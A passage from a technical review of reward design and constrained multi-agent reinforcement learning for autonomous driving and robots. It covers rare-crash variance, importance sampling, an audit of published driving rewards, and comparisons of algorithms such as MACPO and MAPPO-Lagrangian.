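This reply is correct in principle, since it is rational to maximise an expected return that weighs every outcome properly. The dispute is then over whether designers can find the right weights. They would have to decide how many smooth overtakes would offset a death, and revise that number whenever another part of the reward changed. Raising the penalty towards its proper value also increases the variance, which the reply does not address.

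Designers can also change the agent's attitude to risk and leave the penalty alone. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies Markov games in which each agent minimises a risk-adjusted loss. One such measure is the entropic risk, usually written

(1/τ) · log E[exp(τ · loss)].

As τ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary expected loss, and as τ grows without limit, it becomes the worst-case loss. Suppose the loss is minus the return, the penalty for a crash is 100 and the cautious policy always earns 0.90. The reckless policy still scores better at τ = 0.01, but much worse at τ = 0.1. Maximising expected return is therefore one end of a scale, and a designer can move away from it by raising τ, without adding a separate cost function. However, the exponential gives even more weight to the few episodes with a crash, so the agent's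 estimates are likely to be even noisier.

### Near misses and staged accidents

The practical replies are more promising, because an agent does not have to wait for crashes to occur naturally. In *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2022) address the same problem as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Liu and Feng divide the training data into a small critical part and an ordinary part, and assume that the ordinary part contributes nothing to the gradient on average. Under that assumption, setting its contribution to zero removes noise without biasing the gradient estimate. If one sample in a million is critical, the variance can fall by a factor of a million.

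That figure also depends on individual gradients being about as large in ordinary data as in critical data. Liu and Feng think this roughly holds early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. It does not hold when a huge crash penalty dominates the gradient. The variance of pr² comes from the crashes, so removing ordinary driving leaves it almost unchanged. In the shorter journal version, *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), Liu and Feng add that the problem gets worse as cars become safer, because there are fewer dangerous events to learn from.

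The agent needs more critical events, and near misses are the obvious source. It can learn from crashes which actions to avoid and from near misses which ones worked, and Liu and Feng argue that an accurate gradient requires both. In simulated testing, near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). If the same ratio held for the overtaking agent that crashes once in 10,000 tries, it would have a near miss about once in ten. If it crashed once in a billion tries, it would have a near miss about once in a million, which is still manageable in a fast simulator.

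University of Michigan Engineering also reports that training on both kinds of event improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at the university's test facility. This is good evidence that the approach works, but the near misses may not account for all of the improvement, because the underlying method also trains a specialist policy that takes over when the estimated risk is high (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*).

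Penalising near misses changes the objective as well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a driver in dense traffic may sensibly take a gap with only a few metres to spare, because the next one may not come for a long time. A car penalised for taking such gaps might learn to wait indefinitely. Some disasters also happen without any near misses beforehand. A car that doesn't recognise a lane closure may drive normally, with no other vehicle close to it, until it reaches the road workers.

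Designers can also use importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in a simulator and then gives each one less weight. Suppose a designer arranges the simulated traffic so that the reckless policy crashes once in 100 tries, compared with once in 10,000 on the road. Each crash then gets a weight of 0.01, and the estimated expected return remains correct. With a penalty of 1,000 per crash, crashes contribute about 1 to the variance, down from about 100.

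Feng, Sun and colleagues used this idea to test driving software in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the simulated traffic around a car to make aggressive moves at moments chosen so that fewer tests were needed to estimate the car's crash rate. On a two-lane highway, crashes rose from about one in 6 million tests to one in 310. After reweighting to correct for the added aggression, about 91,000 tests gave as precise an estimate as 190 million ordinary ones.

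An experiment from the same project supports the rare-event argument, though here the agent was trained to cause crashes. In a preliminary task, it controlled eight vehicles and received 20 points if it made the tested car crash and nothing otherwise. Standard reinforcement learning got stuck at the start and never learned to cause crashes. When Feng and colleagues removed the 99.3% of time steps that were not critical, the same algorithm succeeded. Ordinary training can therefore fail when rewards are very rare, and changing the data can fix this without changing the objective.

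Importance sampling also works on language models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate the probabilities of outputs as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for the same computing effort.

Another answer is to train on much more simulated driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes training over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, which makes it feasible to run 1/p episodes for many values of p. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that Shashua, one of the three who made the argument in 2016, has since presented a decision-making system built on MARL and billions of hours of simulation.

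These methods all depend on the simulator. To weight a staged accident correctly, the designer must know how often its causes occur on real roads, and nobody knows this precisely for very rare behaviour by other drivers. Liu and Feng warn that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which is why most earlier tests of this kind used short scenes with few vehicles. Reweighting also cannot restore situations the sampler never picked, as He and colleagues note.

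Concentrating on dangerous cases can also make ordinary behaviour worse. In a simple classification task, He and colleagues compared two training sets of the same size. The first covered ten kinds of ordinary case and one kind of exception, and the second covered one kind of ordinary case and ten kinds of exception. Training on the second set rather than the first raised accuracy from 45% to 77% on the nine kinds of exception that only the second included, but lowered accuracy on ordinary cases from 92% to 71%.

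Non-stationarity adds a complication in MARL, because weights calculated for one set of policies become wrong as the other agents learn.

### Limits need data too

Agents that learn to respect a constraint also have too few accidents to learn from. Suppose the limit is one crash in a billion overtakes. An advantage is that the designer no longer has to find a penalty above 90 million. The quantity to estimate is now the crash probability p, and each sample has a variance of only about p, but p is so small that the relative error is no better. By the formula that gave the bound for Waymo's mileage, it takes about 3 billion crash-free episodes to show with 95% confidence that a policy meets the limit.

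*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies an algorithm for learning a constrained Markov game between two opponents. The paper proves that, over T episodes, the total amount by which the players exceed their shared limit grows no faster than √T, multiplied by factors that depend on the size of the game. The upper bound on the average excess per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√T. Ignoring the other factors, this bound reaches one in 10,000 after 100 million episodes and one in a billion after 10¹⁸. The algorithm may do much better than the bound in practice.

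The guarantee also provides less safety than it appears to. Episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it. Each player's movements in this game depend only on its own actions, so players cannot physically get in each other's way. Ding and colleagues also assume that the costs vary randomly around a fixed average. If the constraints could change arbitrarily between episodes, no algorithm could guarantee both a good return and few violations in the long run, even against an opponent who never changed.

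Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues enforce the limit in a planner outside the learned policy, so the agent doesn't need to crash to learn what is forbidden. However, the planner relies on assumptions about how other vehicles will move, and Liu and Feng point out that rare events make such assumptions hard to verify. For example, MIT's assumption that stationary objects stay put could have passed many tests before Talos collided with Skynet.

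## An audit of published reward functions for driving

The size of a collision penalty partly determines whether it can keep a car safe. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the rewards in 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study and asked the researchers who wrote them for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward, discount factor, step length and rules for ending an episode.

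Knox and colleagues devised eight checks. Four can show that a reward function is flawed because it includes hints about how to drive instead of measuring results, ranks a worse drive above a better one, allows too much risk, or contains a loophole that agents learn to exploit. The other four look for warning signs: missing goals, goals counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

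### A parked car and a crash

The ordering test compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so it should have the higher return. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers; in the tenth, cars apparently could not collide. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed had the higher return.

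The usual reason is that rewards for speed or distance accumulate at every step, while the crash penalty applies only once. The 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a popular driving simulator, gave one point per metre of progress and subtracted 0.00002 points for a total wreck, which equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 and a parked car scores 0. CIRL, a 2018 method, added the car's speed in km/h to the reward every tenth of a second and subtracted 100 for hitting another vehicle. A car travelling at 60 km/h makes up that penalty in less than a fifth of a second.

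A penalty for delay can have the same effect. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a car that gets a higher reward by hitting an obstacle than by waiting behind it. One of the audited rewards, which Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka used in 2019 for driving on a roundabout, subtracts 0.1 every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision. If a broken-down lorry blocks the road, a car loses as much reward by waiting for ten seconds as by driving into the lorry, and five times as much by waiting until the 50-second time limit.

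In all nine papers a completed trip scored higher than a crash, so an agent that could drive well would gain by finishing, even where the reward failed the ordering test. The main deterrent to crashing is often the reward the agent would lose from the rest of the trip. Under the CARLA reward, an agent that crashes halfway along the route loses about 500 points, but one that crashes ten metres before the destination loses only about ten, so it has little reason to avoid a dangerous move near the end.

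Knox and colleagues added up the rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers used discounting in training. Omitting discounting probably doesn't explain the failures, because discounting would make a crash late in the trip count for even less. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that one of the seven failures deserves an exception because its car was in a racing video game.

### How many crashes a reward accepts

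The indifference test asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. Let G be the return and p the probability that a trip succeeds. Driving and parking are equally good when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

At that point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. The trip with the crash covers half the route, so the distance per crash is

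(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × route length.

Suppose a parked car scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores 100 and a crash scores −100. Driving then scores the same on average as staying parked when p, the probability of a successful trip, is 0.5. That is one completed trip per crash, or one crash per 15 km if the car covers 5 km on the trip that ends in a crash. If a crash scores −100,000 instead, the car must complete 1,000 trips per crash to break even, which is one crash per 10,005 km.

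Only two of the nine papers had passed the ordering test, and both had reward functions that allowed very frequent crashes. In one, a car crossing a junction received 1 for getting across and −10 for a collision, and lost 0.01 every 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues estimate returns of 0.8 for success, −1 for staying put until time ran out and −10.1 for a crash. A car that crashed once for every five successful crossings, or once per 110 metres, would therefore score about as well as one that stayed put.

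The other paper, LeTS-Drive, had the strictest reward of the nine. It subtracted 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision, where v is the speed in metres per second. The car drove only about 40 metres per trip at little more than walking pace, so a crash scores only about −2,342, compared with −120 for a parked car and −31 for a successful trip. (The audit's appendix prints −516 for the crash, apparently by mistake, since its final result matches −2,342.) With these scores, driving does as well as staying parked even with one crash for every 25 successful trips, or about one per kilometre.

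For comparison, Knox and colleagues took the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37, a rough estimate of the effect of being drunk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards, LeTS-Drive's, allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as this estimate for drunk teenagers. The comparison is rough because police never hear about many minor collisions, whereas a simulator can count every one, but only a very large error could account for a 2,000-fold difference.

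An indifference point is the worst driving that still scores at least as well as parking under the reward. It does not predict how an agent will drive after training. With returns of 100 for success and −100 for a crash, an agent that can avoid crashes without giving up other reward will do so. If avoiding them means giving up other reward, as in the overtaking example from the theory section, the agent may accept some crashes.

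Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every part of the reward in money, which would give the weights a common unit. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued the prevention of one death at $11.6 million. If a 10 km trip is worth $20 more than staying parked, and all other costs are ignored, driving would score higher than staying parked until it caused more than one death per 580,000 trips, or 5.8 million km. That is about 12 times the rate of fatal crashes among the human drivers in the insurance institute's study of Waymo. Pricing everything in money makes the trade-off explicit, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting safety standard is strict.

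### Hints and trial and error

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide the agent towards good behaviour, usually to speed up learning. Designers are tempted to use it in driving because the most important result, arriving safely, comes only at the end. Knox and colleagues confidently identified shaping in 13 of the 19 papers, including penalties for leaving the centre of the lane or changing lanes and a bonus for overtaking. Shaping sometimes guides the agent wrongly. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an erratic driver.

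Shaping can be done safely. A method that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999 adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward at each step, where Φ is a score that the designer assigns to each state, such as minus the distance to the destination. Ignoring discounting, a car that drives in a circle gains nothing, because it loses on the way out whatever it gains on the way back. The best policies stay the same with or without the extra reward. A simple bonus for approaching the destination lacks this property, and an agent may circle forever to collect it.

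Eight of the closely studied papers used shaping, and none of them separated the hints from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee. The two papers without shaping were the only two that passed the ordering test, but this doesn't show that shaping caused the failures. In the CARLA reward, for example, the points for distance would outweigh the crash penalty even without the hints.

Simpler rewards may now be more practical. *CaRL* (2025) rewards a car only for completing its route and reduces that reward while the car breaks softer rules such as the speed limit. This simple reward did worse than a popular complex one with batches of 256 samples per training update, but better with batches of 1,024. A simple reward isn't necessarily strict about collisions, though. If a collision only ends the episode, a car that crashes halfway still earns half the reward for the route, while a parked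 car earns nothing.

Researchers also adjust rewards after watching what agents do. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had changed the weights or terms by trial and error until they were satisfied with the policy. This can remove obvious loopholes, and may explain why the audit found no catastrophic ones. But the chosen weights may suit only one algorithm, one set of roads or one length of training. They may also make that algorithm look better than other algorithms. Knox and colleagues approve of tuning when designers adjust separate shaping rewards, or when designers learn something new about what they want by watching a policy's behaviour.

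Researchers still tune rewards by trial and error, and some have begun to automate the process. *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (2026), which trains several cooperating cars, set its reward weights through repeated training runs, giving priority to safety. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes rewards, receives feedback on the resulting policies and revises the rewards. In one of its robot tasks, scratching a patient's itch, a policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Automated tuning can therefore repeat a human designer's mistake if the score that guides it leaves out the harm.

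### Beginners that learn not to move

A common defence of small penalties is that large ones stop agents from learning to drive. In the earlier example, a successful trip scores 100 and a crash scores −100,000. A beginner that crashes on half its trips averages about −50,000 per trip, so it does better by staying parked, but then it never gets the practice it needs to drive safely.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens during training. An agent that acts at random hits other cars or the edge of the road much more often than it reaches its destination, so its estimates of future reward become too low. The algorithm then makes actions such as accelerating less likely, and eventually the agent may stop moving.

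In several projects, the reward encouraged cars to stop. In *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024), simulated cars shared a junction, and a large penalty applied to the car that should have given way. The policy would have learned to brake to a standstill, so the researchers added a minimum speed that was low enough to avoid collisions. *DriveMind* (2025) reports near-zero speeds under a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. Here, unlike in the first case, no policy can score higher than a parked car, so better training would not have helped.

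Knox and colleagues accept that a beginner may freeze but reject keeping the penalty small for that reason. The true reward should describe the task and stay fixed, even though the penalty an agent can tolerate depends on its current skill. They propose starting with either a good policy or a small penalty that rises to its true value as the agent improves. In the example, once the car crashes on fewer than one trip in ten, designers can lower the score for a crash from −100 to −900 and driving will still score higher than parking. If the penalty rises faster than the car's skill, the car may freeze again.

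In *MILER*, Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (2026) used a similar schedule to train a policy for rough terrain. Penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving started low and rose over the first 2% of training, so that the agent would not learn to stand still. The policy later drove two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 km on a test track without human intervention. This shows that a policy trained with rising penalties can work outside a simulator, although other unusual features of the training may have helped. By the formula used earlier for Waymo's mileage, so short a distance rules out only failure rates above about one per 6 km.

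A schedule only gets the agent past the early stage. Designers still have to choose the final penalty, and a very large one brings back the noisy estimates described in the theory section.

### Driving rewards since the audit

The 2024 review by Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same weaknesses. A dozen of the papers it cites use a flat collision penalty, which is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Most of the reviewed papers add up the terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, with no priority among them. One paper instead ranks its goals, so extra comfort cannot make up for a lack of safety. This ranking is close to a constraint, and it too requires designers to set thresholds by hand.

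Abouelazm and colleagues found no established way to validate a reward except the checks from the earlier audit, which they consider hard to apply. This is a fair objection to the search for loopholes, because nobody can verify by hand that a reward never encourages bad behaviour on complex roads. But the ordering and indifference tests need only three returns and some arithmetic. They can also work for the learned reward models that *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes, because such a model can score a parked car, a crash and a successful trip. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the idea behind the ordering test by measuring how far a reward preserves people's preferences.

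The original audit covered research papers from 2017 to 2020, mostly about a single car learning among traffic that did not learn. It did not cover the rewards companies use in commercial robotaxis. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of multi-agent driving benchmarks, but some of the rewards in those benchmarks are easy to examine.

In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) train up to 16 cars in each simulated scene. A car receives 2 points per metre of progress and 45 for reaching its goal, and loses 6 for a collision. The collision penalty equals the reward for three metres of progress and is less than a third of the penalty for touching the edge of the road, but a collision also ends the car's episode. Zhu and colleagues report that tuning the weights took "extensive iteration".

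Other projects vary the penalty deliberately. Sisask et al. (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, draw each agent's collision coefficient at random between 0 and 1 so that the roads have different kinds of driver. They copied most of their reward from *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), but were unsure whether they had matched it because that paper's descriptions of the reward at stop lines conflict.

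Cornelisse and colleagues gave each car a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.75 for a collision, and let cars continue after colliding. Without discounting, a car that hits another and then reaches its goal scores 0.25, while a parked car scores 0. Yet in 10,000 traffic scenes not used in training, an average of 0.44% of cars collided. Cars can thus learn to avoid most collisions even when the reward ranks colliding and then reaching the goal above staying parked. But each scene lasted only nine seconds, so the rate is still roughly one collision per car every half-hour of driving.

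## Simulation experiments with limits on average harm

In many published reward functions for driving, the penalty for a crash is smaller than the reward for a few seconds of progress. Researchers who prefer a separate limit on harm have tested it mostly in simulators, where they can train agents with and without it. Agents trained with a limit generally cause much less harm than agents whose rewards ignore harm. The few experiments that compare a limit with a well-chosen penalty show little or no advantage for the limit.

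### The constrained Markov game

A constrained Markov game is a Markov game with costs and limits added. In the version that Gu and colleagues use for MACPO, all the agents share one reward R. The team looks for the joint policy π that maximises the expected return

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)],

while each agent i keeps its own expected cost under its limit cᵢ:

Jᵢ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜⁱ)] ≤ cᵢ.

Both sums run over the time steps t. An agent may have several kinds of cost, each with its own limit, and a joint policy that meets every limit is called feasible. An agent's total cost Jᵢ depends on every agent's policy, because the other agents influence which states come next. If one robot becomes more aggressive, another can start to exceed its limit without changing its own behaviour.

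For agents that compete, Ding and colleagues use a constrained Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing its own policy unless the change breaks the limit. If the players share one limit, one player can take up most of it. Suppose two firms' robots are allowed a combined total of one near miss per hundred trips. If the first firm's robots already cause 0.9, the second firm's have only 0.1 left, and neither firm can do better on its own without breaking the limit.

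### MACPO: small steps in a random order

If all the agents change their policies at once, each one's cost estimates are out of date immediately. MACPO therefore updates them in turn. Its theoretical version works as follows:

1. Estimate how much better or worse each action is than the current policy's average, separately for the team's reward and for each agent's cost.
2. Put the agents in a random order.
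3. Let the first agent choose the policy that most improves the estimated return, provided that it stays close to its old policy and its estimated cost stays under the limit with a safety margin.
4. Let each later agent do the same, given the new policies of those before it. Its margin also covers their changes, and it may not move so far that it could push another agent over a limit.
5. Start again with a new random order.

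The safety margin is ν · D. Here D is the largest difference between the old and new policies in any state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. The factor ν is

ν = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)²,

where max|A| is the most that any single action can change the expected cost. Gu and colleagues prove that if the agents follow this procedure exactly, the expected return never falls and every agent's expected cost stays within its limit after every update. The proof needs a starting policy that already meets the limits.

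These margins are strict. With γ = 0.99 and max|A| = 1, ν is 39,600, so an agent one unit below its limit may change its policy by a KL divergence of only about 0.000025. For a choice between two equally likely actions, that is a move from 50% to about 50.4%. Learning at this pace would take far too long, and nobody can check the largest divergence over every state of a complex simulator.

The practical version of MACPO therefore limits the average KL divergence. The limit is 0.0065 in most of the experiments, about 260 times the value in this example. The algorithm also replaces the curves for return and cost with straight lines near the current policy, and drops the margins, including the allowance for how the other agents' updates affect an agent's cost. If an update breaks the cost limit, the algorithm takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost. These changes make MACPO usable,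 but the theorem no longer covers it. Removing the allowance for other agents matters most for collisions, because whether a robot's usual route is safe depends on what the others have just learned to do.

### A price that rises while agents exceed the limit

Gu and colleagues' other algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, is simpler. It subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, the method outlined in the background section. The basic rule for adjusting the weight λ, called the multiplier, is

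new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured cost − limit)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier acts as a price on harm.

The robot in the warehouse aisle earns about 7.0 if it enters at once and 6.0 if it waits. Entering at once leads to a meeting in a tenth of the episodes, and waiting leads to none. Suppose the limit is one meeting per hundred episodes, or 0.01, and η is 50. Training starts with λ = 0, so the robot enters at once and exceeds the limit by 0.09.

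- After one update, λ is 4.5. Entering is now worth 7.0 − 0.45 = 6.55, so the robot still enters.
- After two updates, λ is 9.0 and entering is worth 6.1.
- After three updates, λ is 13.5 and entering is worth 5.65, so the robot switches to waiting.

The cost is now 0.01 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.5 per update. After eight more updates, λ is 9.5 and the robot starts entering again. In the long run, the robot enters in a tenth of the training rounds, and the average cost is exactly the limit, 0.01. But training keeps alternating between a policy whose cost is ten times the limit and one that is stricter than necessary, so the final policy depends partly on when the engineers stop training. Smaller steps and policies that change gradually reduce these swings.

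Unlike this rule, the published pseudocode for MAPPO-Lagrangian resets the multipliers before each agent's turn. The settings allow five steps of size 0.001 per turn, so if the pseudocode is followed literally, one unit of measured excess raises λ by only 0.005 before the next reset. The settings also list a multiplier coefficient of 0.78. If λ starts there and really is reset each time, the method is close to a fixed penalty of 0.78 per unit of cost.

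### When a limit equals a well-chosen penalty

In the aisle, entering at once and waiting are equally good when the penalty is 10. The best policy within the limit enters at once in a tenth of the episodes and has a return of 0.1 × 7.0 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.1. A designer who fixed the penalty at 10 would get a return of 6.0 after the penalty. Adding back the penalty on the allowed harm, 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, gives the same 6.1.

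This holds for single agents in general. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that, for a broad class of policies, the highest return within the limit is equal to

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [J(π) − λ(cost of π − limit)].

For a single agent, then, some penalty gives the same best value as the limit. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes from this that a constrained problem is no harder than an ordinary one, apart from finding the right multiplier. The paper also discusses the limitations of learning from weighted rewards. The aisle example shows one of them, which is that a penalty can give the right value without determining the right policy. At a penalty of exactly 10, the robot has no reason to prefer entering in a tenth of the episodes to entering in all of them.

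With several agents, even the values can differ. Suppose two robots carry a long load together, and each chooses a short route through a busy hall or a long route around it without knowing the other's choice. If both choose the short route, the team earns a reward of 1 but disturbs people in the hall, which counts as a cost of 1. If both choose the long route, the reward and the cost are 0. If they choose differently, the load jams, and the reward is 0 and the cost is 1. The average cost per trip may not exceed 0.5.

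If the robots could toss a shared coin before each trip, they would take the short route together half the time and earn 0.5 on average. Without the coin, the best policy within the limit is for each to take the short route 29% of the time, which earns only 0.086. No size of penalty leads them to this policy. Below a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, they do best by always taking the short route, which breaks the limit. Above 1, they do best by always taking the long route. At exactly 1, these two policies tie, and both score higher than the 29% policy.

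Chen, Zhou and Huang prove in *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that limits and penalties can lead to different solutions in this way when cooperating agents choose their actions independently. They also study an algorithm that avoids multipliers, but it also has a gap, and neither kind of algorithm is always better. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues reach a similar result for constrained Markov potential games, in which a single function tracks what each agent gains by changing its own policy. They call the multiplier approach "inapplicable and potentially unsafe" for such games.

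The result depends on which joint policies the agents can use. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (2023) proves that the gap disappears in a cooperative model whose set of policies is convex, so that any mixture of two available policies is also available. A shared coin would provide such mixtures in the load example, as the traffic light does in the theory section.

This weakens the argument that a limit is just a penalty in another form. It doesn't favour MAPPO-Lagrangian, though, because that algorithm also works by setting a penalty.

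### Legs and joints as agents

The original experiments tested both algorithms on simulated robots whose body parts count as separate agents. One task splits a four-legged robot called Ant between two or four agents, each controlling some of its joints. The robot has to run down a corridor, and each step counts as 1 unit of harm if the robot is within 1.8 metres of a wall or has fallen over. In another task, a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah has to stay at least 9 metres from a moving bomb. The harm limits are 0.2 for Ant and 5 for HalfCheetah. Other tasks use robot arms, including a pair that puts a peg into a hole.

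Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with three return-only algorithms over five training runs each. IPPO trains every agent separately, MAPPO gives the agents a shared estimate of the team's future reward, and HAPPO updates the agents one after another. All three return-only algorithms broke the limits by a wide margin. The two constrained algorithms started from unsafe policies, so the theorem would not have applied to them anyway. They still quickly reduced the measured harm to about zero and kept it there, but they gave up some reward to do so. MAPPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than MAPPO on the Ant tasks, but neither constrained algorithm earned more than HAPPO on any task.

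Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, repeated the comparison on seven tasks in which a robot earns more by running faster but must respect a speed limit. Figures are given relative to the cost limit and to MAPPO's reward:

| Algorithm | Cost ÷ limit | Reward ÷ MAPPO's reward | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 6.3 to 39.2 | 1 | 0 of 7 |
| HAPPO | 17.2 to 39.1 | 1.04 to 2.79 | 0 of 7 |
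| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 0 to 0.84 | 0.28 to 0.60 | 7 of 7 |
| MACPO | 0.01 to 1.30 | 0.22 to 0.53 | 3 of 7 |

The default limit is 25 speeding steps in an episode of 1,000, so a robot at 39 times the limit was speeding almost all the time. MACPO, the algorithm derived from the theorem, exceeded the limit in four tasks. MAPPO-Lagrangian, whose updates have no such theorem behind them, never exceeded the limit, but it was often more cautious than required. In six of the seven tasks, it reached at most 2% of the limit.

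These experiments provide little evidence about collisions between machines. The agents are legs of the same robot, so they can't collide as vehicles do at a junction, they have no separate interests, and no agent from another manufacturer joins partway through. The tasks do, however, test whether agents can learn to keep a shared cost down, which is a necessary first step.

The comparison is also one-sided. Gu and colleagues added walls and bombs to existing tasks but kept the original rewards, so the return-only agents had no direct reason to avoid them. The speed tasks are even more one-sided, because the robot gets more reward for breaking the limit. The results show that agents ignore harm when their reward doesn't discourage it. Defenders of collision penalties would readily accept that, but they would want to see MAPPO trained with a sensible penalty, which neither comparison includes.

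### Two cars merging

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) simulates cars that can crash into each other. In its merging task, one car drives on a main road while another joins from a side road that ends at an obstacle. Each car gets a reward of 2 for keeping its speed in a target range. The first to cross the finish line gets another 10, and the second gets another 5. A collision has a cost of 5.

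The main-road car is the leader and chooses its action first, taking into account how the other car, the follower, will probably respond. The constrained algorithm, CSQ, estimates future reward and future collision cost separately for every pair of actions. Each car then picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is below a threshold. This is stricter than a single limit on average cost per episode, because the threshold applies at every decision.

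Once training had settled, CSQ had no collisions, while Bi-AC, an unconstrained leader–follower algorithm, had them in about 10% of episodes. CSQ also earned more reward. Zheng and Gu report similar results on a roundabout. Both algorithms let one car go first, so the leader–follower arrangement alone can't explain the difference. But the constraint isn't the only difference between them, because Bi-AC also uses a different learning method.

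The size of the collision cost also matters. It is 5, the same as the extra reward for arriving first instead of second. If Bi-AC's reward subtracted that cost, a small penalty still left many crashes, much as the audit of driving rewards would suggest. If it didn't, Bi-AC was another agent whose reward left out harm. Either way, the test doesn't show how Bi-AC would have done with a penalty of 50 or 500.

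Two further tasks include MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian for comparison. At a junction without traffic lights, a constrained leader–follower algorithm for continuous steering and acceleration was slightly safer than MACPO and earned almost the same reward. On a two-lane racetrack, where the older algorithms never became very safe, its reward was several times theirs. Zheng and Gu attribute this to the follower's knowledge of what the leader is about to do. The leader could communicate this under a return-only algorithm too. Such communication would require the cars to agree on who leads, and cars from different companies currently have no common way to do so.

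### Who is to blame for a shared violation

When three robots push one package into an obstacle, the team's cost doesn't show which robot should have acted differently. Penalizing all three equally can make things worse. Perhaps one should have pushed sideways while the others kept going, but an equal penalty discourages all three from pushing, and the package stops moving.

*SafeDiSTL*, introduced earlier for its single team budget, divides the blame for a violation among the robots according to their influence. After each simulated episode, it calculates how much a small change in each robot's action would have changed the package's clearance from the obstacle, including later effects. Suppose the influences are 6, 2 and 2 at a moment when the violation gets worse by 3 centimetres. The robots' shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, so their costs are 5.4, 1.8 and 1.8. These average 3, so the team's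 total cost is the same as if each robot had been given a cost of 3.

The cost rises only when a violation is worse than any earlier one in the episode. If the package is too close by 1, 3, 2 and then 4 centimetres, the cost rises by 1, 2, 0 and 1, for a total of 4, which is the worst violation in the episode. The multiplier depends on this total, not on how the blame is divided.

The experiments used six training runs per method and tested each run on 500 starting positions. With one obstacle, the results were:

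| Method | Reached the goal | Kept clear of the obstacle | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, reward only | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL with equal blame | 0.5% | 74.4% | 0.2% |
| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian kept the package clear three times as often as MAPPO, but it was no better at delivering the package safely. The version with equal blame almost never delivered the package, though it otherwise looks quite safe. A different rule for adjusting the multiplier raised its rate of safe deliveries to 5.6%, still far below SafeDiSTL's. Dividing the blame clearly helped in this task. With three obstacles, every method did badly, and SafeDiSTL's rate of safe deliveries fell to 3.5%.

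The comparison with the older algorithms is less controlled than the comparison with equal blame. In this task and the next, MAPPO and SafeDiSTL trained one network on all the robots' experience, whereas MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian trained a separate network for each robot. The MAPPO-Lagrangian baseline was also the version that keeps resetting its multipliers. Both choices may have worsened the older algorithms' results. As in the earlier studies, MAPPO's reward contained no penalty for touching the obstacle.

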